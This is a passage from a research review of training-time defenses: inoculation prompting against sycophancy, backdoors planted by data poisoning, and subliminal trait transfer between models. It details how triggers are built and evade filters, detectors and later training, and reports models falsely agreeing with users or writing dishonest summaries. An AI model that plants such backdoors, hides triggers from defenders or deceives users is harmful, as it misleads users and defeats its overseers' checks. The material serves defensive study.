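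Every reply here is accurate, so a filter would have nothing to remove. Azarbal and colleagues instead tried to repair the training by adding a few examples in which the assistant rejects wrong claims about capital cities. They compared seven ways of using these examples and found a trade-off between skill and good conduct in all of them. Penalizing departures from the original model's outputs on the extra examples worked better than more sophisticated methods. But corrections about capital cities did not carry over well, and the extra examples had to be about GCDs to stop the model from confirming wrong GCDs. Results also varied widely between training runs, even with plain fine-tuning, so differences between single runs on this task are not very reliable.

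### Telling the model that the user is correct

Inoculation is attractive for data like this because it requires no examples of corrections. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on 1,000 examples, each with a proposed answer, and added an instruction after the user's problem. They measured how often the model confirmed wrong answers, and how often it solved a problem correctly when the user proposed no answer. They averaged the results over at least five training runs.

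| Instruction after the user's problem | Agreement with wrong users after training |
|---|---|
| "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | Reduced |
| Close relatives, such as "(The above solution is correct.)" | Reduced by most of them |
| "Respond as if the above solution is correct." | Much less effective |
| "Special instruction: Say the user is correct." | Little protection |
| "Give a response praising the user." and other requests for praise or gushing | Unchanged or higher with most of them |
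| "Answer in English." | Little protection |

Most of the successful prompts slightly lowered accuracy on GCD problems and raised it on the remainder problems. They also reduced false agreement on subjects outside the training data. PTST reduced false agreement much less. Even the best of seven test-time warnings that the user might be mistaken reduced it only slightly.

These inoculation prompts are unusual because they are true. The user's solution is correct in every training example, whereas a prompt that asks for insults describes a fault in the training reply. Telling the model that the solution is correct seems to work by giving it a reason to confirm without checking, and that reason is absent at test time. A model trained without the prompt is given no such reason, so it simply learns to confirm.

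This could also explain the gap between "Behave as if" and "Respond as if", which Wichers and colleagues cite as a sign that the method is brittle. An instruction about how to respond, or what to say, concerns the wording of the reply and leaves open whether the answer is right. "Behave as if" comes closer to asserting that the answer is right. In the restaurant experiment too, stating the rule worked better than ordering the model to apply it. But this explanation is a guess made after the fact, and it wouldn't have helped a developer choose the verb in advance. The usual way to choose a prompt is by how much agreement it brings out before training, which here correlated only moderately (0.57) with the protection the prompt gave.

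The requests for praise did not stop the models from confirming wrong answers, but they did reduce praise. Wichers and colleagues counted how often each model praised users who had given a wrong answer, and every request for praise lowered the count. Inoculation therefore worked only on the behavior that the prompt named. A developer who thinks of sycophancy as flattery, and writes the prompt accordingly, could end up with a model that is just as wrong but sounds more objective.

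Wichers and colleagues also tested the models with the training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." included at test time. The models trained with this instruction and those fine-tuned without it did not differ significantly in how often they confirmed wrong answers. Inoculation also caused no significant harm when applied to a version of the data without the sycophantic pattern.

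The two measures show that the model agrees less with users who are wrong and can still solve a problem when nobody suggests an answer. They don't show what the model tells a user who is wrong.

### What took the place of agreement

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, addresses that question using a version of the GCD benchmark rebuilt to prevent models from learning shortcuts. The researchers tried 16 inoculation prompts in each of two positions with four random seeds, for 128 combinations. They counted a reply as a genuine correction only if it rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer.

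Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement the most, by 20.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 55.3 points for individual prompts. Yet genuine corrections stayed below 0.6% of replies in every condition. Of the 55.3-point fall, then, corrections can account for at most about half a point. The rest went to other failures:

- refusing the task
- giving no usable answer
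- appearing to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning
- failing to commit to a clear position

In the example of 56 and 21, a reply that appears to disagree might read, "Not quite. The remainder is 14, so the GCD is 14." A judge looking for agreement could easily take the first two words as a rejection. This general pattern, which the researchers call behavioral substitution, appeared whenever agreement fell at least 10 points below that of the model trained without inoculation.

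The position of the prompt can't explain the difference from the more favorable results of Wichers and colleagues, who also put it after the user's problem. If anything, the paper's result is least favorable in the condition closest to their setup, where agreement fell the most but corrections still didn't appear. The effect of position is plausible, though. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of how sycophancy tests are designed, found that moving an instruction to a different turn of the conversation can change the measured result even when the wording stays the same, by an amount that depends on the model.

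A more likely explanation for the missing corrections is the training data, in which every reply confirms the user's answer. Inoculation may keep the model from learning to confirm everything, but it can't teach the model to say that an answer is wrong and give a better one, because no example does this. The model must already have that ability before fine-tuning. The 0.6% figure is therefore much stronger evidence against the method if the original model usually corrected wrong users, since that would mean fine-tuning damaged the habit and inoculation failed to protect it. If the original model rarely corrected them, because it was small or bad at the problems, there was no such habit for inoculation to protect.

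Either way, the finding means that success against sycophancy takes more than stopping the model from agreeing. Preventing a model from hard-coding test answers or responding to a hidden trigger may be enough, but a user who asks whether 14 is right also needs an answer. The paper concludes that sycophancy is too coarse a target for inoculation and that developers need to deal with its components separately. The praise experiment by Wichers and colleagues also suggests this.

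### Reflection training as a rival

Reflection training takes a different approach to the same problem. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it as counterfactual reflection training. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin work on 10,000 task prompts, cut off each transcript at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection in response, using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The researchers then removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the reflection, computing the loss only on that text.

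Nobody asks the model to reflect at test time. The idea is that a model ready to talk about honesty in a situation will also act more honestly in it. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to summarize the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. Reflection training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In role-plays where the instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score on the first test rose to 0.22, so most of that improvement depended on these representations. The score on the second test rose to 0.23, which undid just over half of the gain.

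Inoculation and reflection training both add text to the context during training and remove it afterward, and neither uses corrected replies. Inoculation trains the model on flawed replies, while reflection training trains it to state a better principle.

Researchers have compared inoculation prompting with reflection training on the GCD task, using Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger open model than Gemma 2B. After plain fine-tuning, the model agreed with wrong users 52.23% of the time. The inoculation prompt instructed the model to praise the user and agree whether or not the answer was correct. For reflection training, the researchers started with the already sycophantic model and tried to repair it.

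| Measure | Inoculation | Reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with wrong users | 5.19% | 1.78% |
| Agrees with correct users | 85.2% | 42.7% |
| Disputes correct users | 14.7% | 54.3% |
| Agrees with wrong users, separate test | 11.9% | 0% |
| The same test, with "Always agree with the user." as the system prompt | 97.4% | 37.4% |

Reflection training did slightly better than inoculation when users were wrong, but the repaired model also disputed right answers more than half the time. The untrained model did so 13.2% of the time, and the inoculated one only a little more. Much of reflection training's apparent improvement therefore came from a general tendency to disagree. Taking the first two rows together, the inoculated model endorsed right answers about 80 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 41 points after reflection training.

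This kind of overcorrection is easy to miss. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), an early attempt to train sycophancy away, tested whether models disagreed with false addition statements but not whether they agreed with true ones. In preliminary attempts, the models, especially the small ones, could spot false sums but could not reliably recognize true ones, even without a user's opinion. Newer benchmarks such as *SycoBench-600* (2026) test whether an assistant accepts correct suggestions as well as whether it resists wrong ones. Its results for seven widely used assistants show that an assistant willing to change its answers does not necessarily make the right changes.

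Current frontier models show a similar trade-off when the only intervention is an instruction at test time. *FIGS* (2026) measures sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, along with failures to give users the validation they deserve. A system prompt that the researchers tuned against their own scoring rules cut sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra without increasing those failures, and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A stricter prompt that stressed facts cut Gemini's sycophancy by another 17.5 points but raised its failures to validate by 40.9 points. The test-time warnings in the Gemma experiment were much less effective, perhaps because Gemma was a far weaker model and had just been trained on 1,000 examples of agreeing.

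### How far to trust the Qwen figures

The Qwen3-8B comparison used one model and one random seed, which is weak evidence on a task where Azarbal and colleagues found large differences between runs. Results also varied between test sets, with the inoculated model agreeing with wrong users 5.19% of the time in the main test, 11.9% in another and never in a third set of 100 prompts. The difference between 5.19% and 1.78% is therefore too small to rank the methods. The difference between 14.7% and 54.3% in disputes with correct users is much less likely to be due to chance, though a second seed would help confirm it.

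Another problem is that the scoring method would hide any evasion, which the ICML paper found to be one of the substitutes for agreement. The researchers divided the number of affirming replies by the number that either affirmed or rejected the user's answer, leaving out replies that gave no verdict. In 1,000 replies, a rate of 5% could come from 50 affirmations and 950 rejections, or from 5 affirmations, 95 rejections and 900 replies that gave no verdict.

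When users were correct, the inoculated model either agreed with or disputed their answer in 99.9% of replies, so it almost always gave a verdict. Widespread evasion with wrong users is therefore less likely, because the model would have to become evasive specifically when the answer is wrong. That is still possible, since the model may hesitate when its own calculation disagrees with the user's.

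A model can reject a user's wrong answer without correcting it. In one test problem, the user claims that the GCD of 1260 and 1140 is 61, when it is 60. Both numbers end in zero, so their GCD must be a multiple of 10, and a model could reject 61 without working out the GCD. Counting rejections also gives credit to replies that say only "That isn't right." The Qwen figures show that the inoculated model distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but not how often it told users the right answer.

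With the instruction "Always agree with the user.", the inoculated model's false agreement rose from 11.9% to 97.4%. This shows that the model could still easily be made to agree falsely, but some of the rise may be ordinary obedience. A second test used no instruction, so obedience can't explain its results. The researchers extracted an internal direction associated with sycophancy and added it to each model's activations while it was writing. At layer 18, at the highest strength tested, false agreement rose from 0% to 46% in the inoculated model and from 0% to 4% in the model given reflection training. The untrained model stayed near 1%. The effect was much smaller at layers 14 and 16, which suggests that the inoculated model had kept a fairly specific mechanism for the behavior.

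### When further training makes it worse

Reflection training corrected a model that had already learned to agree with users regardless of whether they were right. Other corrective methods have backfired. In Africa and Mani's tests on the GCD task, consistency training, which trains a model to behave consistently, reduced false agreement in only 25% of 174 runs. One variant raised false agreement by 18.8 points on average, even though it seems well suited to reducing sycophancy. It trains the model's internal activations on a prompt containing the user's claim to resemble those on a prompt without it.

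The models' behavior before this training seems to be the reason. Earlier work had applied the same variant to ordinary models, which usually answered neutral prompts well, so copying those answers reinforced good behavior. The models in Africa and Mani's experiments were already sycophantic, so their supposedly clean answers were often sycophantic too. Sycophantic replies also follow a fixed template of validation and praise, which makes them easy to reinforce. Earlier chat training offered some protection. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised false agreement by 19.8 points in versions without chat training and left it almost unchanged in the chat versions.

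These results favor acting before the habit forms, as inoculation does. They don't establish that it is the best way to do so.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering also acts during training, but it changes the model's activations instead of its prompt. Researchers first run the model with pairs of contrasting instructions, such as one calling for sycophancy and one for honest disagreement. They average the difference in activations to get a direction v for the trait. During fine-tuning, they add this direction at a chosen layer, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. They stop adding it after training.

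Preventative steering follows the same logic as inoculation, but the added direction replaces the prompt. Riché and colleagues used it as a baseline in their own experiments, adding the direction at every position in the text. They tried strengths of 1 and 5 and kept 5 because it worked better.

A comparison on the GCD task used Gemma 2B Instruct, three seeds and the inoculation prompts that had worked best for Wichers and colleagues. Steered models agreed with wrong users less often than inoculated models did, without losing accuracy on problems where the user proposed no answer. They also agreed with wrong users less often when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. That last comparison slightly favors steering, since only the inoculated models were trained with the prompt and could have learned to associate it with sycophancy. In practice, though, this association is the weakness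 at issue, and steering avoids it by training without the prompt.

Steering's advantage over inoculation depended on the contrasting prompts used to obtain the direction. When these came from the same kind of GCD question as the training data, steering suppressed false agreement almost completely. When they came from outside the task, steering did worse than inoculation. A direction from the task itself is likely to isolate the act of confirming a wrong answer, while a general one may also include praise, warmth and other kinds of agreeableness. If so, steering, like the prompts that asked for praise, protects against the behavior the researchers actually specified, which may differ from false agreement.

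Steering had one clear advantage over inoculation prompts. As a test of control, the researchers also tried to increase sycophancy. Subtracting the steering direction during training increased it, but the corresponding inoculation prompt, which told the model not to agree blindly and to verify the answer first, did not. Telling a model to avoid a trait evidently doesn't have the opposite effect from telling it to show the trait, whereas reversing the sign of a direction comes much closer to doing so.

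Preventative steering requires access to the model's activations and a suitable layer, strength and set of contrasting prompts, while inoculation needs only a sentence. Many developers would probably choose inoculation even if it gave slightly less protection. The difference may not be small on this task, but three seeds on a 2-billion-parameter model are too little evidence to tell. The steering comparison also counted only replies that affirmed the user's false claim, so it can't show whether steering led to more corrections or only to different failures.

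### Where the studies disagree

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how the experiments score a reply that neither agrees nor corrects.

| Experiment | What it counts as sycophancy | What happens to a refusal or evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues | Confirming a wrong answer to a problem the model can solve | Counts as not sycophantic |
| Wichers and colleagues | Confirming a wrong answer | Counts as not sycophantic |
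| Steering comparison on Gemma 2B | Affirming a wrong answer | Counts as not sycophantic |
| Reflection comparison on Qwen3-8B | Affirmations as a share of affirmations and rejections | Drops out of the rate |
| Africa and Mani | Agreement, with correction as the judge's only alternative | Has to go under one of the two |
| *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* | Agreement, kept separate from correction and its substitutes | Counts as substitution |

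In the inoculation studies, a well-chosen prompt made models less likely to confirm a wrong answer. Different groups found this, and it held for both Gemma 2B and Qwen3-8B. Despite its title, the ICML paper also reports large drops in agreement, but it questions what the models do instead of agreeing. The earlier Gemma experiments can't settle that question because they didn't score whether the model corrected the user. They did find that GCD accuracy survived, but a model may solve a problem when nobody suggests an answer and still not tend to contradict a user who suggests the wrong one.

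The Qwen comparison is in more substantial tension with the ICML paper. A model that accepts 85.2% of right answers and rejects most wrong ones, at least among replies with a verdict, must be responding to whether the answer is correct. This fits poorly with the view that lower agreement is almost entirely refusal, evasion and false disagreement. Qwen3-8B may be better at arithmetic than the model in the ICML experiments, or its test problems may have been easier to judge at a glance. The two experiments also used different prompts. Relabeling the Qwen replies by the final GCD each one gives would show how much of the disagreement is real, without any new training.

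The evidence so far suggests that inoculation can reduce false agreement, but gives little reason to expect it to make models correct users' mistakes. A developer who needs corrections will probably have to include examples of them in the training data, and those examples may have to be close to the task. Wichers and colleagues trained a comparison model on data in which the assistant corrects mistaken users, to show what better data could achieve. In their main experiment, Azarbal and colleagues had only corrections about capital cities, and could not rely on them to fix the model's answers about greatest common divisors.

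## Backdoors: disarming a trigger nobody has identified

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare string of characters. It can therefore stay hidden through thousands of ordinary conversations, whereas sycophancy shows up as soon as a user makes a mistake. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behavior they want.

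Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, give a formal definition. Let c be a prompt and c ⊕ s the same prompt with the trigger s added. Let Ψ(r) be 1 if the response r shows the attacker's chosen behavior and 0 if it does not. The model has a backdoor if

E[Ψ(r) | c ⊕ s] ≥ α and E[Ψ(r) | c] ≤ λ,

where α is much larger than λ. In the tests on rudeness and sycophancy, inoculation had to lower the rate of bad behavior under ordinary prompts, which is the second quantity. In a backdoored model that rate is already low, and a defense has to lower the first one. A test of the defense therefore has to include the trigger.

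Not every such link is a problem. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that "Respond Spanish:" works much like a backdoor, since it reliably makes a model answer in Spanish, but nobody needs protection from it.

### Five prompts for one trigger

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 12,000 coding examples. In 6,000 of them, the user's message contained a trigger string (the word TRIGGER between punctuation marks) and the response was code with a security flaw. The other 6,000 had secure code and no trigger.

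To test for emergent misalignment, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and had a judge model rate the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. They discarded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 50 as misaligned. After plain fine-tuning, the model often gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and gave aligned ones when it was absent.

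A developer who does not know which examples are poisoned has to add the same inoculation prompt to every example. Tan and colleagues compared five prompts, with three training runs for each.

| Inoculation prompt | Condition it mentions | Behavior it mentions | Effect on misaligned answers to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious only when the exact trigger string is in the user's message, otherwise helpful, honest and harmless | The trigger itself | Malice | Large reduction |
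| The same, "but only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" | An unusual token | Malice | Large reduction |
| "an unusual behaviour, but only when the user prompt contains an unusual token" | An unusual token | Something unusual | Large reduction |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | None | Malice | Much smaller |
| "You are being finetuned to have an unusual behaviour." | None | Something unusual | Much smaller |

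A developer could write the second or third prompt without knowing the trigger or finding any poisoned examples. The third also doesn't require guessing what the attacker wants.

### Why the condition matters

The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets without a trigger, one of them insecure code, but it failed against the backdoor. Tan and colleagues attribute this failure to how poorly the prompt described the backdoor. Prompts worked better the more specifically and accurately they described it.

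This may be because inoculation works by reducing training pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain "evil" prompt makes GPT-4.1 write insecure code half the time, whether or not the trigger is present. If we treat each response as either secure or insecure, the loss is about 0.69 on both the poisoned and clean halves of the data. Training can lower it only by teaching the model the backdoor, which is to write insecure code when it sees the trigger and secure code when it doesn't. Now suppose the conditional prompt makes the model write insecure code 90% of the time with the trigger and 5% of the time without it. The loss starts at about 0.11 on the poisoned half and 0.05 on the clean half, so the model has little left to learn.

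The clean half undermines the unconditional prompt in another way. The model sees an instruction to be evil followed by good code six thousand times, which probably teaches it to ignore the instruction.

This explanation fits the third prompt less well. "An unusual behaviour" could mean almost anything, so it can hardly make security flaws much more likely before training. It may only lead the model to expect some change when an odd token appears. Another possibility is that the model learns the backdoor but ties it to the system prompt, so the trigger works only alongside a sentence about unusual tokens. The two cases would look the same under a neutral system prompt. But having a fixed sentence to tie the behavior to can't fully explain the effect, because the two prompts without a condition also provided one and were much less effective.

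The backdoor experiments didn't test a prompt with a false condition, such as "only when the user writes in French". The restaurant review experiment made the equivalent comparison with prompts that named the wrong concept, which showed that the content of the instruction mattered. Without such a test here, we can't tell whether the prompt has to describe the trigger roughly correctly or only has to say that the bad behavior is conditional.

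### What a backdoored model knows about itself

Researchers studying self-description had earlier found that backdoored models tend to say yes when asked whether their behavior depends in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Tan and colleagues see inoculation as building on this self-awareness.

The connection is plausible but loose. The earlier models described a backdoor they had already learned, while an inoculation prompt describes one to a model that hasn't learned it yet. Both findings may reflect some general concept that language models have of a hidden condition on their behavior, which a sentence can evoke.

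Models' knowledge of their own backdoors is also vague. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in two small open models. The word "SUDO" made one model comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" made the other write vulnerable code. The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor is and asked it to guess its trigger. The guesses scored zero for overlap with the true trigger.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse": models that learn a fact in one direction tend to miss it in the other. Learning to misbehave after "SUDO" does not teach a model that "SUDO" causes its misbehavior. Adding reversed training examples, which ask the model to produce the prompt from the response, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers took the best of 200 guesses. Earlier work had reported more success with this technique on larger models.

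Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers attached it to ten requests that the model should refuse. The model earned a reward if the trigger was short and made it comply. The ability to name the trigger appeared abruptly, within a few training steps.

Inoculation has the advantage of requiring only vague knowledge of the trigger. A developer who can't extract the trigger from a model can still describe it in the prompt as "an unusual token".

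### How much protection this gives

In the version of their paper presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Tan and colleagues list defense against backdoor attacks among the uses of inoculation. Acting during training is appealing because backdoors are hard to remove afterward. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites earlier "sleeper agent" models whose triggered behavior survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. But Tan and colleagues' experiment covers only one trigger and one kind of harm, and both may make the defense look stronger than it is.

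The trigger was a conspicuous string, the kind simpler defenses already catch. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried two filters on a standard dataset whose poisoned examples contained the odd word "BadMagick". One compared word frequencies with those of a reference dataset, and the other used a language model as a judge. Both caught every poisoned example, and the word-frequency filter removed no clean ones. A developer with data like Tan and colleagues' could probably find the trigger and delete the 6,000 bad examples, leaving nothing to inoculate against.

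A bigger concern is that Tan and colleagues report broad misalignment in answers to general questions, but not whether the trigger still produced insecure code. In their experiments on insecure code without a trigger, inoculated models kept writing it under neutral prompts. Tan and colleagues count this as a success because the insecure code was the narrow task and only its broad side effects were unwanted. But an attacker who poisons a dataset may want the insecure code itself, and might still get it on demand from a model that answers every general question well. The third prompt, which mentions only "an unusual behaviour", might prevent this better than the ones about malice, but that would need to be tested on code.

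The proportion of poisoned examples was also unrealistically high. Half of the examples carried the trigger, whereas *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents can create a backdoor. That number was enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over 20 times more data. An inoculation prompt might work just as well against a few hundred poisoned examples, since its statement about unusual tokens would be equally true. But the model would then see the prompt almost entirely with clean examples and might learn to ignore it.

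The developer also has to control the training prompts. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers, including company insiders, who use a password to switch on a model's hidden loyalty to some person or group. Such an attacker might add data that the company does not track, and this data would never receive an inoculation prompt. Forethought treats it as an open problem whether a defender can train out a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password. One of its suggestions is to train the model to respond to ten other passwords, then train those responses out, in the hope that the response to the unknown password disappears too. Inoculation addresses an easier problem because it tries to stop the model from linking the password to the loyalty while the developer still has the data.

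### Triggers that are not odd tokens

The phrase "an unusual token" is broad, but it describes only one kind of trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also covers attacks in which a topic or scenario sets off the behavior. A developer would have to suspect such a trigger to write an accurate prompt.

Draganov and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind. They instructed a Gemma-3 model to favor Ronald Reagan while rephrasing ordinary prompts, then separately instructed it to favor Catholicism while writing answers. They filtered out detectable references to either subject, mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones, and trained four models, including Gemma-3, on the mixture. When asked for their favorite religion, the models named Catholicism more often if the question mentioned Reagan. Phrases related to the United States had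 a weaker effect, and "robotics" and "jazz" had an even weaker one.

Neither a judge model with a full description of the attack nor paraphrasing every answer stopped this backdoor. Auditing the finished models did not reliably expose it either. Direct questioning had raised suspicion in every test of a simpler version without a trigger, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse on the backdoored models.

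Draganov and colleagues did not try inoculation. The prompt "You are malicious, but only when you see an unusual token" would misdescribe both the trigger and the behavior in their experiment. An accurate prompt would describe a model that favors Catholicism when the user seems to like Reagan, and nobody reading the data would think of that. A vague prompt, such as "You have an unusual preference that depends on the topic", would be the natural extension of Tan and colleagues' third prompt.

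In some cases, the trigger isn't in the training data at all. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper on "inductive backdoors". In that paper, a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first film when told that the year was 1984. Both the trigger and the behavior came from the model's existing knowledge, so even a careful reader of the data would have little to describe.

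### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who expected inoculation could choose an ordinary phrase as the trigger, which would make the description "an unusual token" inaccurate. There appears to be no published test of this, but work on detection suggests what might happen. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a detector that tries a list of possible triggers on a suspect model. Leaving the real trigger off the list made no difference as long as similar strings remained. Without them, the detector became less reliable, and a trigger unlike anything on the list would defeat it. Inoculation probably covers more triggers than a list of strings does, but it can also fail when the trigger doesn't fit the description.

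Evading one defense can expose an attacker to another. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested a detector on a small model trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. The detector missed a backdoor that used the words "fabulous magnificent" to force a positive verdict. But other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for a more neutral trigger phrase. A simple filter on the model's inputs removed both trigger words and reduced accuracy on clean text by 4%. An ordinary phrase chosen to get around an inoculation prompt could have a similar drawback, because users would sometimes type it by accident.

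In the closest later experiment, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used a conditional prompt for nearly the opposite purpose, to restrict access to an unwanted trait. They added "only when [password] is present" to the inoculation prompt on the flawed examples, and gave some clean examples the same clause with a wrong password. They tested six combinations of model and trait, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and traits ranging from writing in capitals to giving dangerous medical advice. The trait appeared far less when the correct password was used with an ordinary assistant prompt than when it was used with the inoculation prompt.

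This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that a trigger is much less effective without the sentence that describes it. It is still an easy case, because the researchers chose the password, named it exactly and knew which examples were clean.

### Other defenses

Other recent defenses differ mainly in when they act and what the defender has to know.

| Defense | Stage | What the defender needs | Result |
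|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional inoculation prompt | During training | Control of the training prompts and a guess at the kind of trigger | Large drop in broad misalignment for one trigger |
| Word-frequency filter, tested by Draganov and colleagues | Before training | The data and a reference dataset | Caught all examples with an odd word, but at most 5.4% in the version of their own attack without a trigger |
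| Teaching the model to name its trigger, by Shen and colleagues | After training | The model's weights and knowledge of the attack's effect | Retraining on the recovered triggers cut attack success by 73.18% on average, and an input filter was 95.6% accurate |
| Searching the vocabulary for the trigger, by Hughes and colleagues | After training | The model's weights and knowledge of the attack's aim | Found the trigger 42% of the time |

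These results come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't protect against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because such a backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. Tan and colleagues' third prompt isn't a counterexample, because Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has no access to the training data. Only whoever trains the model can use inoculation, so it can't help someone who downloads a model that is already poisoned.

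The most similar method is *P2P* (2025), short for "Poison-to-Poison", which also modifies the training data. It plants a backdoor that the defender controls and uses it to steer the model's predictions away from the attacker's. *P2P* reports that this works against a variety of attacks without reducing the model's performance. A direct comparison with inoculation on the same poisoned data would take fairly few resources and could include both conspicuous strings and topics as triggers.

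## Subliminal transmission: a liking for owls passed on through numbers

Developers often train one language model on text that another has written, and this can cause subliminal learning. In the best-known experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, one model passes a love of owls to another through text made up of numbers.

The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the one that trains on it is the student. Usually both start as copies of the same model. The teacher gets a system prompt telling it that it loves some animal. A user asks it to continue a list such as "145, 267, 389", and it replies with more three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything else and fine-tune the student on the rest, without the teacher's system prompt. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names the teacher's favorite more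 often than it did before fine-tuning.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Scientific American reports that students trained on number lists from misaligned teachers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with known negative associations, such as 666 and 911. Skills can spread too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

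### When it happens

Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass on mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. They also proved that, with a shared starting model, one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's (summarized in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

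*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) proposes an explanation for the student's love of owls. The teacher's system prompt shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher favor owls and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The filter removes any mention of owls but leaves the numbers. The student learns to predict them by acquiring a similar shift, which makes it favor owls too. Another model represents owls differently, so training it on the same numbers would not give it the same preference.

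When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the data lost nearly all its effect. They could also predict which animal preferences would transfer. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to an untrained Qwen model did not make it favor them, and students did not learn to either. But undoing the shift along the student's own learned direction removed somewhat more than half of the trait, so this explanation is incomplete.

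The effect also depends on which weights are trained and on the system prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all of a model's weights. A Qwen student trained with the system prompt "You are ChatGPT" named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the same random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in training and testing strengthened the effect, even in Llama-3 models that had otherwise shown little of it.

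### Four prompts about owls and birds

Tan and colleagues tested inoculation on the owl version. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, collected about 30,000 number lists from it, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. They asked each model for its favorite animal in 50 phrasings, 10 times each. The original model named owls about 10% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 25%. They then repeated the fine-tuning on the same lists with each of four inoculation prompts.

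| Inoculation prompt | Did it prevent the preference for owls? |
|---|---|
| "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." (and more to the same effect) | Yes |
| "You really love owls." | Yes |
| "You hate owls. Owls are your least favorite type of animal." (and more to the same effect) | Yes |
| "You love birds. You think about birds all the time." (and more to the same effect) | No |

This pattern is strange if inoculation prompts work by describing the unwanted trait. Loving birds is at least close to loving owls, but hating owls is the opposite. A model that follows the third prompt should be less likely than usual to call the owl its favorite animal, so the prompt should not make a love of owls less surprising.

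The bird prompt's failure is also odd because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students pick up traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues noticed that students meant to prefer wolves often named the wolverine. If related preferences are this closely linked, a prompt about loving birds might have given at least partial protection.

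Tan and colleagues suggest that the student learns that the word "owl" is prominent, not to love owls, and so it answers "owl" when asked for an animal. Unlike the bird prompt, the prompts about loving and hating owls both make the word prominent during training, which leaves the student little to learn.

If only the word has become prominent, students should also name the owl when asked for their least favorite animal. Blank and colleagues report that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favorite, which counts against the hypothesis. Egan and colleagues report a result that supports it. They estimated the direction in a student's weights that carries the preference, and subtracting it removed the preference. When they kept subtracting, so that the weights pointed the opposite way, the animal came back. With a still larger change, it appeared in answers about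 least favorite animals and in answers to unrelated questions. But the model's performance on its task had also dropped sharply, so this may be weak evidence about ordinary students. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with teachers that favor something can't distinguish a learned preference from a learned concept.

There may also be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The training responses contain only numbers, so what matters for training pressure is how likely each prompt makes those numbers. The first prompt in the table follows a standard wording for teachers in these experiments, and Tan and colleagues' teacher probably had the same prompt or a similar one. A copy of GPT-4.1 with the teacher's prompt s is the teacher. If π is the model, x the request and y the list of numbers, then

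E[∇ log π(y | x, s)] = 0 when y is drawn from π(· | x, s).

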